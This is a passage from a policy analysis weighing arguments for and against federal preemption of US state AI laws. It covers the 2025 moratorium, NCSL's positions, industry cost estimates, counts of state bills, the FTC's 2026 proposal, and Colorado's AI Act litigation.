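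NCSL's objection is stronger as an argument about how Congress should use its power to preempt state law than as an argument that Congress lacks that power. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, takes the moratorium as evidence of "persistent structural pressures to centralize authority". A member of Congress could vote against preemption because of that worry without believing that preemption is unconstitutional.

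The Senate version probably did not amount to "coercion" in the legal sense. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed drinking under 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it found coercion because states that refused to expand Medicaid could lose all their existing Medicaid money. Losing a share of a new $500 million fund is much closer to the highway case, though NCSL could still fairly call the condition heavy-handed.

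The Byrd Rule claim fared better, at least at first. Storey wrote in May that a provision broadly preempting state AI laws "would certainly violate the Byrd Rule", because its main purpose was to limit state power, not to change the budget. Tabin said more cautiously a week later that the moratorium "could be found ineligible". The Senate never tested the House version against the rule. Ted Cruz rewrote it as a condition on broadband funding, and the Senate Parliamentarian allowed the new version for that reason, as Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision* reports. The rewrite suggests that NCSL had identified a real weakness in the House text. But Cruz was able to repair it within weeks, and the Byrd Rule does not apply to a preemption clause in an ordinary bill.

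### Which laws were at risk

NCSL's list of state laws threatened by the clause depends on both how it reads the clause and what it says states had enacted. The longest version, in Tabin's testimony, covers laws on algorithmic bias, transparency, consumer protection, deepfakes, scams against older people and children, the noise and energy costs of data centres, and "quite possibly" children's use of social media.

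Much of this is correct. A law requiring employers to test hiring software for bias regulates an automated decision system on any reading. Americans for Responsible Innovation also concluded that the House and Senate texts could have sweeping effects on rules for algorithms well beyond frontier AI. The case for social media is less clear, but a feed that ranks posts produces recommendations, and the definition covered systems that do so to influence human decisions. The case for data centres is the weakest, because a noise limit on a building full of servers regulates the building, whatever software the servers run.

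Tabin also described the clause as a moratorium on "enactment and enforcement", although the text Tabin then quoted barred only enforcement. But Tabin described the exceptions fairly, telling Vermont's legislators that the bill would spare criminal laws against AI-generated child abuse material and general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The reading on general laws was more generous to the bill than its literal wording, which appeared to require a law to meet several conditions at once to be exempt.

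This disagreement over the exceptions supports NCSL's prediction of litigation. If NCSL's own lobbyist could read the clause in a way that differed from its literal wording, a company facing a penalty would have had good reason to ask a judge to interpret it. The prediction was never tested, because the Senate struck the moratorium before the bill became law. The argument is also stronger against vague preemption clauses than against preemption itself. It still applies to later bills such as the FRONTIER Act, where the undefined word "new" could prompt the same kind of lawsuit.

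### Experiments and the duty to act

NCSL's main reply to the complaint that 50 legislatures produce 50 sets of rules is that Congress can learn from the differences. Storey wrote that a moratorium "eliminates opportunities to test and refine regulatory models through localized experimentation". An essay in Lawfare disputes this empirical claim. It argues that a real experiment has a testable hypothesis, data collection, an analysis of the results and ideally a replication, and that state AI laws rarely include any of these, so the "experiments" may be permanent interventions.

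The criticism is right about most statutes, but NCSL's argument doesn't require a designed trial. If one state requires incident reports and its neighbour does not, Congress can compare the two. The comparison will be rough, and of little use if neither state collects data or ever repeals a law that fails. NCSL's own resolutions lapse after a year unless members vote for them again. Legislatures that want to defend their AI laws as experiments could add similar clauses to those laws.

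NCSL has also argued that states are obligated to act when the federal government does not. This is legally wrong, because states have broad power to legislate for health and safety but no general duty to use it. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally require a state to protect people from private harm. NCSL's argument is much stronger as a claim about democratic responsibility. Legislators whose constituents are losing money to voice-cloning scams owe them some answer, and telling them to wait for Congress is a poor one if Congress is not advancing a bill.

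NCSL's older internet policy states the obligation more carefully, as one to act "when and if necessary" to protect constituents. Under that condition, a legislature may reasonably decide that existing fraud law is enough. The obligation also weakens as Congress does more. If Congress passed a statute with real duties and enforcement, NCSL would need to argue that states should be free to go beyond an adequate federal law, as well as to act where there is none.

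Some of the evidence that states act quickly is not relevant to preemption. At NCSL's July 2026 summit, James Maroney, a Connecticut Democrat, and Doug Fiefia argued that states can respond more nimbly to AI's effects on jobs through education and retraining, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers tout states' agility in responding to AI's effects on labor market* (2026). They may be right, but retraining programmes don't regulate AI, and none of the federal proposals would have banned them.

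### The defence bill and the executive order

Maroney also leads NCSL's AI, Cybersecurity and Privacy Task Force with Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican. Task force members visited Congress in mid-November 2025, around the time House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the defence bill. On 20 November, NCSL's new president, the Illinois Democrat Marcus Evans, and its president-elect, Barry Usher, condemned attempts to override state AI laws by statute or executive action. "The best path forward is partnership, not preemption," they said in a statement reported in MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation wrong* (2025).

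NCSL says that opposition from state lawmakers helped keep preemption out of the defence bill. This modest claim is plausible, but others were pressing Congress at the same time. The joint letter from 280 state legislators went out on 24 November. Two days later Matsui (2025), a California Democrat in the House, and her co-signers told congressional leaders that they strongly opposed using the bill to revive the moratorium. Their opposition may have counted for more than the state legislators' because members of Congress vote on the bill. The timing doesn't show how much each group mattered, especially as some members may have objected because their state legislators had asked them to.

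The success was also brief, since President Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. Evans and Usher had rejected executive action three weeks earlier, and NCSL's directive covers "the administration" as well as Congress. The order does not seem to have persuaded legislatures to stop. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

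### The federal law that NCSL would accept

NCSL wants federal AI law, provided that states can add to it. The amendments in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026) ask Congress for:

- a strong baseline on data privacy, transparency in AI-driven decisions and human oversight of critical systems, which states can build on;
- clear savings clauses, transition periods and ways to coordinate, so that states can keep enforcing their own laws;
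- required reporting for models that pose significant risks to national security or public safety, at low compliance cost;
- evaluations of the most advanced models before release, for dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons;
- a voluntary database of AI incidents;
- consultation with states while Congress and agencies write the rules.

The third and fourth items are new since 2025 and bring NCSL's position close to that of supporters of federal frontier-safety law. NCSL also asks for "narrow" federal expectations on high-risk uses and warns against unnecessary burdens. So it would object to the FRONTIER Act less for regulating frontier developers than for stopping states from doing the same.

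The amendments' terms are specific enough to apply to that bill and the Great American AI Act, though they name neither. The June 2026 draft included federal duties and a savings clause, but it would have barred states from adding to those duties in model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has the same defect in its three areas, with no end date. Lori Trahan's floor proposal of November 2026 comes closest to meeting the amendments' terms, because more protective state laws would survive.

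NCSL opposes "any attempt" to preempt state laws, but it plainly does not mean to rule out a federal floor, as it asks for a strong baseline two sentences later. There is some tension between the two positions, because even a floor preempts some state laws. NCSL's request for savings clauses is also a small concession that Congress may preempt some state laws, since a savings clause is useful only in a bill that preempts something.

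NCSL's policy on data breaches suggests how it might bargain if Congress decided to preempt state AI laws anyway. In that policy, NCSL asks that the federal law be strong, that it preempt only state laws inconsistent with the federal standard, and that state laws still apply to companies it doesn't cover. NCSL has not proposed these terms for AI, but the last would protect state reporting rules for small developers, which the FRONTIER Act as introduced might displace.

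## The case for preemption and where the two sides disagree

Supporters of preemption argue that AI is a national product, so a state that regulates it also regulates people who never voted for its legislators. They add that small companies, unlike large ones, can't afford to follow many sets of rules.

### The supporters' argument

On 9 June 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than 100 other business associations wrote to Senate leaders supporting the ten-year moratorium. They argued that companies would build one national product to satisfy the states with AI rules, so people in other states would get a more limited product too. A moratorium, they wrote, would give Congress time to write "tailored regulations" for the whole country.

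Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter that the free-market group and dozens of think tanks and trade bodies sent to Congress on 28 January, argues for preemption on democratic grounds. The signers feared that "a small number of states" would in effect set national standards. Voters in Idaho, for example, cannot vote out California legislators. The signers asked Congress to preempt certain AI-specific state laws temporarily, without saying for how many years, while existing laws continued to apply.

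Jay Obernolte, who helped draft the moratorium, has worried more about whether Congress or the states act first. In April 2025 he warned that if Congress didn't act, "all the states are going to get out ahead of us", according to Nextgov's *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation* (2025). This is a reasonable fear for someone who wants a national rule, because members of Congress will want to defend laws their states already have. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), Obernolte calls the moratorium "a messaging amendment" that he never expected to get out of committee. He said Congress should "go first" and define which subjects belong to the states.

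He also said that preemption and federal rules should come in the same bill, which concedes much of what the state legislators had asked for in June 2025. The January coalition conceded less, since its signers still wanted states to stop while Congress worked out a framework.

Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. At the December 2026 panel with Doug Fiefia, he said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective and that companies needed a harmonised national approach. Keith reports that he cited online safety laws that require a service to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information it can use to do so. He also warned that states might define AI products differently, and that small companies might leave states where compliance became too hard.

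Conflicting duties are a better argument for preemption than the number of rules, because a company can often satisfy rules that differ without conflicting by following the strictest. But Schruers's example comes from online safety, and the FRONTIER Act would leave protections for minors to the states. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed a narrower remedy, in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and courts would set aside a state rule only where it directly conflicted with federal law.

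The complaint that a few dominant states set the rules for the others is also in some tension with the complaint about a patchwork. The strictest state sets the rules for other states only if companies build one product to its standard, and companies that do so avoid the cost of building 50 versions. Both problems can exist, but mostly for different laws.

State legislators also have a partial answer to the objection about democracy. In a letter to House leaders, a bipartisan group of California legislators pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based in their state (Members of the California Legislature, 2025). Much of what California regulates therefore happens in California. The Constitution also does not forbid every state law that affects other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's limits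 on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. Congress may still decide that such effects justify a national rule.

### What the patchwork costs

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) has the largest estimate, a gain to the federal government of about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $39 billion would come from cheaper professional services. CCIA calculates this figure by assuming that uniform rules would raise AI adoption among contractors by 20%, multiplying that by a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI, and applying the resulting 3% to $1.3 trillion of contracts.

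The other $561 billion would be extra tax revenue. CCIA starts from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It adds the whole gain to the Congressional Budget Office's baseline, labels the result GDP "with" preemption, and takes 17.3% of the difference as tax. This would be right only if AI added nothing to GDP by 2035 while state laws stood. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the gain, the revenue would be about $56 billion. CCIA calls its figure conservative because it uses the lowest of four forecasts, but even that forecast covers AI's total effect, not the share due to preemption. In another version of the calculation, CCIA's chief economist, Wagener, estimated up to $269 billion.

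Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, cites a survey in which 65% of small businesses were concerned about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI rules. The Chamber's 2025 letter also included a finding that 25% of small business owners avoid AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns. That finding dates from September 2024, when few state AI laws were in force, so some owners may have been thinking of copyright, privacy or ordinary liability. The App Association (2025), a trade group for small technology companies that supports preemption, concedes that the full financial impact "remains unclear".

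Crenshaw also cites a California privacy rule on algorithms that is projected to cost businesses over half a billion dollars. But this is the cost of one state's rule, and a federal rule with the same content would cost about as much in California and add costs in the other 49 states. The cost of a patchwork is only the extra expense caused by differences between states' rules, and none of these figures measures it separately.

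The small-business argument also gives little support to the current federal bills. A small company is much more likely to buy a hiring tool or add a chatbot to its website than to train a frontier model. It therefore mostly has to follow laws on the use of AI, which both the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave in place. The 2025 moratorium would have done more for small companies, but it would have done so by suspending most of the protections the legislators were defending.

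### How much state law is at stake

Both sides have cited large numbers of state AI bills. By May 2025 NCSL had counted about 550 that year, and The Markup (2025) reported a Transparency Coalition count of nearly 600 in 45 states. In the same week the App Association (2025) said it was tracking more than 900, and by June the Chamber was citing over 1,000. Far fewer became law. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the 2025 total at roughly 100, while *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports a count of 159 by New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

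| Count | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | States with a new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, from NCSL data | 2025, data updated 10 July | 1,134 | 131 | 40 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | All of 2025 | More than 1,000 | Roughly 100 | 38 |
| Brennen | All of 2025 | Not given | 159 | 46 |
| Brennen | 1 January to 1 July 2026 | Not given | 109 | 29 |

The trackers' totals differ partly because their counts end on different dates. CCIA's data predate California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two laws of 2025 that matter most to frontier developers. The trackers also define an AI bill differently. The Chamber included local measures, and the 1,000 bills cited in a Lawfare essay included some federal ones. Brennen counts data-centre laws separately. NCSL's narrower category for bills on the private sector held 589 in 2025, according to *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state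 legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). That is about half of the 1,134 bills in CCIA's table.

By CCIA's count, states enacted just under 12% of the bills they introduced, but the rate varied widely. New York enacted five of 131, Massachusetts none of 54, and North Dakota ten of 12. Bill counts are therefore a better measure of how freely legislators file bills than of what companies must obey. CCIA nonetheless projects that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws", but offers no evidence that every new law would create a conflict.

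Many of the bills would not have regulated private companies. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa found that the largest group in 2025, a fifth of the total, concerned how state agencies buy and use AI. Consumer protection came next with 113 bills, many of which relied on existing rules against deceptive practices, followed by transparency and labelling with 91. The other two subjects in the top five were child safety and biometrics (including deepfakes).

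In the first half of 2026, 29 states enacted AI laws, down from 39 in the same period of 2025, and the number of laws fell slightly from 121. Ten of the other 21 legislatures were still in session. Fourteen of the laws covered companion chatbots and similar products, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Others covered professional licensing and prices set by algorithms. Brennen thinks Trump's executive order may have steered legislators towards subjects it exempted, such as child safety, though he notes that these would have attracted attention anyway.

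Very few of these laws target the companies that build the most powerful models. Brennen's centre counted 268 state AI laws in the 18 months to July 2026. By his account, three of them put duties specifically on frontier developers: SB-53, the RAISE Act, and a Connecticut law whose relevant provision protects whistleblowers. Illinois legislators had also passed SB 315, which requires a yearly outside audit, with nearly unanimous support, according to ABC News. With California's two older laws, on training data and watermarks, the total is about six. More laws apply to developers in other roles, such as when a company that trains a model also runs a chatbot that a state regulates.

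The legislators' warning that federal preemption threatened hundreds of state laws was reasonable for the 2025 moratorium, but it doesn't apply to the FRONTIER Act, which would displace only three or four statutes. For the same reason, an industry count of 1,000 bills offers little support for the Act.

Legislators also reply that states copy one another, and frontier AI laws mostly support them so far. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that a later amendment make it nearly identical to California's law. A Massachusetts bill used the same text. But Illinois departed from this pattern by requiring audits, and Botero and Zweifel-Keegan expect further divergence. Chatbot laws already differ, with Republican-backed bills more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight.

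### Whether there is a federal vacuum

State legislators say they act because Congress has not. According to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker favors ‘issue by issue’ approach to AI regulation* (2025), Obernolte said that Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB-53, told him he felt "obligated" to propose AI rules only because Congress had done so little. Obernolte took this as a sign that state legislators know the job belongs to Congress, but it equally supports their claim that nobody else was doing it.

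Congress has taken some action on AI, including passing the Take It Down Act, but the bills that cleared House committees in the summer of 2026 had stalled by September. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replies that many existing laws already apply to AI. He proposed a "learning period" moratorium in May 2024. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, quotes his list of remedies that a pause on new laws would leave in place, including civil rights law, product recalls, product defect law, consumer protection and lawsuits under the common law. This is a good answer to the worry that preemption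 would leave AI companies free to do as they like. However, much of the list is state law, so the answer holds only if a federal bill clearly leaves general state law in force. Obernolte told Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025) that the moratorium would not stop states from enforcing traditional consumer protection laws, but its text did not make this clear.

General law also works mainly after somebody discovers a harm. Federal civil rights law forbids an employer to reject an applicant because of her race, whether a manager or a program makes the choice. But if she does not know that software scored her application, she has little reason to sue. A state law requiring employers to tell her would fill that gap. Requiring frontier developers to report incidents before anyone has been hurt would also fill a gap. Existing remedies are a much stronger argument against a state law that only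 restates a ban on fraud for AI.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on how that ban applies to AI. Trump's executive order had directed it to issue one, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains. Under the proposal, a company might deceive its customers by steering an AI system towards undisclosed ideological aims. The FTC (2026) said that Colorado's AI law appeared to coerce companies into altering outputs in this way, and that federal law impliedly preempts such a law to the extent that they conflict.

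The proposal does little to fill a regulatory gap, because it contains no duty to test models or report incidents. Its claim to preempt state law is also doubtful. Another law firm, Steptoe, points out that the proposal is guidance rather than a rule, and the digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws "that Congress has not displaced". The FTC's own reasoning also weakens the argument that state and federal law conflict. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the commission accepts that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about its model's aims. If so, the company could adjust its model to comply with a state law and satisfy the FTC by telling customers what it had done.

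Voluntary commitments go further on safety. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. These steps resemble what the FRONTIER Act would require. But a company that abandons a voluntary audit breaks no law, and the accord offers nothing to job applicants rejected by an algorithm.

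Five days before the accord, the attorneys general of 23 states had asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols", according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). The article's list names 24 states, plus the District of Columbia and American Samoa. The attorneys general said they were already using state law to hold frontier developers accountable, but that federal oversight was "urgently needed". Supporters of preemption can fairly cite this as an admission that states can't handle the largest risks alone. But the attorneys general did not ask Congress to displace state law, and a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, would satisfy their request as well as a ceiling would.

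Some supporters of preemption also make a legal argument. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that Congress's inaction does not give states authority to fill the gap with sweeping AI laws. This is true, but states don't need authority from that inaction. They already have the power to protect their residents, provided that they do not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively. Congress's inaction therefore matters more to whether a state AI law is good policy than to whether it is valid.

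### Whether enacted laws deserve more protection than future ones

A preemption bill could spare laws that states have already passed and block only later ones. One reason to do so is that companies have spent money on compliance and residents have made plans that rely on the laws' protections. Another is that voters' representatives debated and passed these laws. Matsui and her co-signers objected in November 2025 to overriding "duly enacted" state laws.

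The objection is that this would preserve the differences that preemption is meant to remove. It would also reward states for acting early. California could keep its frontier law permanently, while a state whose legislators had waited for better evidence could never pass one. If Congress announced the cut-off date in advance, legislatures would have a reason to rush bills through before it.

Ted Cruz cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a model for the AI moratorium. Congress first banned state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016, though Cruz described it as a ten-year ban. States that already taxed internet access could continue until 2020. The act shows that Congress can protect existing state laws for a while and then phase the protection out. It also gives state legislators a reason to distrust a promise that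 preemption will be temporary.

Colorado shows that a rule based on dates can work badly. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said it would need edits and that Congress should provide "a needed cohesive federal approach". A year later he supported a federal moratorium, though a spokesman said he would prefer one of two to four years. The legislature meanwhile postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026.

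On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block enforcement of the Act. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the Justice Department joined the suit against the state two weeks later, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days after that. The foundation counts this as the first win for the department's AI Litigation Task Force. But the attorney general had already agreed to a pause, so the order is weak evidence that the Act was unconstitutional. The foundation itself notes that lawsuits are a slow way to preempt state laws because each can challenge only one.

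Polis signed a much narrower replacement on 14 May, before the original Act had taken effect. Supporters of preemption can say that Colorado enacted a law its own governor doubted and that federal pressure helped to remove it, while legislators can say that a state corrected its own mistake as Congress was still debating. The timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered, but Colorado's legislators had been arguing over revisions since well before xAI sued. Other states did not follow the 2024 model, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad laws on algorithmic discrimination in 2026. This roughly fits the argument that states are laboratories of democracy, in which other states decline to copy an unsuccessful experiment, except that Colorado replaced its law before anyone could observe the results.

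If Congress had spared enacted laws and banned new ones in 2025, Colorado would have kept its 2024 Act, and the ban might have blocked the Act's replacement because it was a new law. A bill that protects existing statutes would therefore have to let states amend them, at least to make them weaker. Judging which version was weaker would be as hard as it is under floor preemption. The federal government still objected after Colorado narrowed the law. In July the FTC named the revised Act as one that might lead companies to deceive their customers.

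Reliance was a weak reason to protect the 2024 Act, because no resident had yet received its protection, although some companies had probably begun to prepare. It is a better reason to protect SB-53, which has applied since January 2026, but a federal law that imposed the same duties would also protect what developers have spent and what the public expects. Democratic choice is not a reason to favour older laws, because voters who elect a legislature in 2028 have as good a claim to be heard as those who elected one in 2024. It supports a federal minimum that states can exceed at any time, rather than a cut-off date that protects only earlier laws.
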